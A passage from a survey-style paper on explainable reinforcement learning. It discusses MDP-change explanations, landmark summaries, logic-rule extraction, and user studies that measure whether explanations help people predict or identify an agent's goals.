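for every state s about which the user had an expectation. Here π̃ is the expected policy and π′ is the agent's policy in the changed MDP. In this paper ψ maps original actions to new ones, the opposite direction to the action embedding. If each transform adds to the total change and never reduces it, the first solution found is also the smallest.

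Training an agent for every candidate takes a lot of computation. With 20 possible transforms and at most three in an explanation, there are 1,350 combinations. Finkelstein and colleagues save time by starting from an already trained policy and updating it first near the states the transform affects. They also test transforms in groups. For example, if removing all the walls changes nothing, they don't test the walls individually, although this can miss the smallest explanation.

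The method was tested in 12 environments by measuring the share of states in which the agent's action matched the expected one. The basic search scored highest, but in one environment it took more than seven times as long as the version with all the shortcuts. The version with all the shortcuts still reached 84% in its worst single-agent environment. A planner with an incomplete model of the environment simulated the users, so the results show that the search can find a suitable change, but not whether a person would understand it.

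The method also assumes that any surprise comes from the user's ignorance. If the taxi visited the fuel station because of a flaw in its training, the user would be right to be surprised, and a search that found a matching change would explain the flaw away. The result also describes newly trained agents, so it supports a claim about the original network only if training produces the same behaviour each time.

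A latent MDP could greatly reduce the computation this search needs, because value iteration on a table of probabilities would replace training. However, the expected behaviour usually involves actions that the agent doesn't take, and the table's probabilities are least reliable for those actions.

### Landmarks and logical rules

Some users want a short list of milestones. *TLdR* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2020) uses landmarks for this, which are facts that become true at some point in every successful run of a policy. For a trip to catch a flight, these could be reaching the station, the shuttle stop, the airport and the gate. In one set of benchmark problems, policies with an average of 3,973 reachable states had about six landmarks each.

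The method needs a known MDP. It converts the policy into a simpler planning problem that allows every real run and possibly some impossible ones. These extra runs can make the method miss a landmark but can't make it report a false one. The impossible journey from A to G in the corridor model is harmless here because it still passes through B. If a model learned from recordings lacks a rare route that avoids B, however, B will wrongly appear to be a landmark.

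Logical rules describe the agent's choices instead of its milestones. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) record an agent's runs, describe each state with user-defined predicates, and search for the shortest rules that account for the actions. For robots that carry shelves in a simulated warehouse, one rule is that a robot turns right when it is carrying a requested shelf and the delivery point is to the east.

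Such rules are easy to read, but these covered only a minority of the agents' behaviour. Veronese and colleagues measure this with the activation rate, the share of the agent's actions that the rules also produce in the same states. In the warehouse, it rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. The rules captured loading a shelf much better than moving, probably because there are many ways to move to the same place. For example, a robot can turn left three times instead of turning right.

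The activation rate can also be high for uninformative rules. Several rules can apply at once, and the measure only requires the agent's actual action to be among their results. Rules that allowed every action in every state would score 100%.

Veronese and colleagues also compare rules from different stages of training and find that they keep changing after the reward has levelled off. They take this as a sign that the policy is still developing. But the activation rate is 30%, so some of the change could come from the rule learner producing different partial descriptions of much the same behaviour.

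### What the user studies measured

Veronese and colleagues avoid user studies, which they consider too dependent on the audience. The results of such studies also depend heavily on what participants are asked to do.

In 2022, Boggess and colleagues recruited 116 people through university mailing lists. Each participant used both versions of an explanation, on different questions of similar difficulty, then rated each version for understanding, satisfaction, detail, completeness, usefulness for answering the questions, and what it showed about the robots' reliability and trustworthiness. The 2023 study of plans had 88 participants and a similar design. Its baseline explained only the first failure in a plan.

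| Comparison | Correct answers | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Chart of tasks or animation (2022) | 1.8 or 0.9 out of 2 | chart significantly higher only for completeness |
| Filtered or unfiltered answers (2022) | 5.2 or 2.3 out of 6 | filtered higher on all seven |
| All failures or only the first (2023) | 3.1 or 0.6 out of 4 | all failures higher on four of seven |

The chart doubled the number of correct answers, but people did not report understanding the robots any better with it. Boggess and colleagues suggest that people simply liked watching the animation. In the 2023 study, participants did not rate the fuller explanations as significantly more complete, although the baseline left out facts they needed. They could not know how many failures there were.

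The sample questions for the filtered and unfiltered answers offer either "yes" and "no" or a choice of five actions, so guessing would earn about 2.4 out of 6. The unfiltered answers may not have helped at all. In the 2023 study, guessing "yes" or "no" would have earned 2 out of 4, so the baseline's 0.6 probably means that many people chose "not sure", which was reasonable because the explanation lacked the necessary facts.

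These questions also test whether people can apply an explanation they are shown. A participant could answer "Based on the explanation, does robot III rescue victim A?" correctly even if the explanation were wrong about the robots. A stricter test would score answers against new runs of the original agent. The CAPS study came closer, since participants had to predict the agent's next action.

People can predict a single action without knowing what the agent is trying to achieve. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations help people identify an agent's goal. They trained agents to play Ms. Pacman with four different goals: eat dots, eat power pills and ghosts, survive, or lose a life quickly. They then showed 100 people explanations of an agent's behaviour and asked which of the four goals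 it had, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct goal |
|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation from training | 53.0% |
| Rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

The two explanations that included predictions did best, which supports the case for models of what happens next. But the forecast of rewards helped mainly with the agent whose goal was to lose a life, because only that agent's forecast included negative rewards. For the other three goals, people did little better than chance.

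Participants were often overconfident. When the explanation described the next action, their more confident answers were less likely to be correct. For all four explanations, accuracy did not correlate with participants' ratings of how well they understood the explanation or how easily they could identify the goal. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that ratings measure users' opinions, not whether an explanation works. They call for tests of what people can do with an explanation, with ratings as a complement.

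Sreedharan and colleagues gave people a policy and 13 facts about it, and asked them to choose four for a summary. The 41 people who passed a comprehension check made 164 choices, and 76% of these were landmarks, although landmarks made up less than half of each list. This shows that summaries made of landmarks resemble the ones people would write themselves, but it doesn't show that reading one helps anybody predict the agent.

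### Questions about learned latent states

Users can read all these answers because a person wrote the predicates or facts in them. A learned latent state also has bits without names. In the corridor model, with the codes 00 for A, 01 for B and 10 for G, B is the only target for the question "When can the agent reach the goal in one step?" The shortest formula is "when the second bit is 1". It is correct in the model but means nothing to the user, because the second bit is learned and has no name.

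One way around this is to use the learned representation only for sorting, so the user would see ordinary situations rather than latent codes. *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) clusters runs by strategy in a learned latent space, then finds landmarks for each cluster among the original states. Similarly, a latent MDP could select the states that answer a question, and its decoder or recorded examples could show what those states look like.

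An experiment could test whether people can use such answers. It could give one group answers in written predicates and another group decoded latent states, then ask both to predict new runs of the original agent. It should include questions that the written predicates can't express, because learned states could help most with those.
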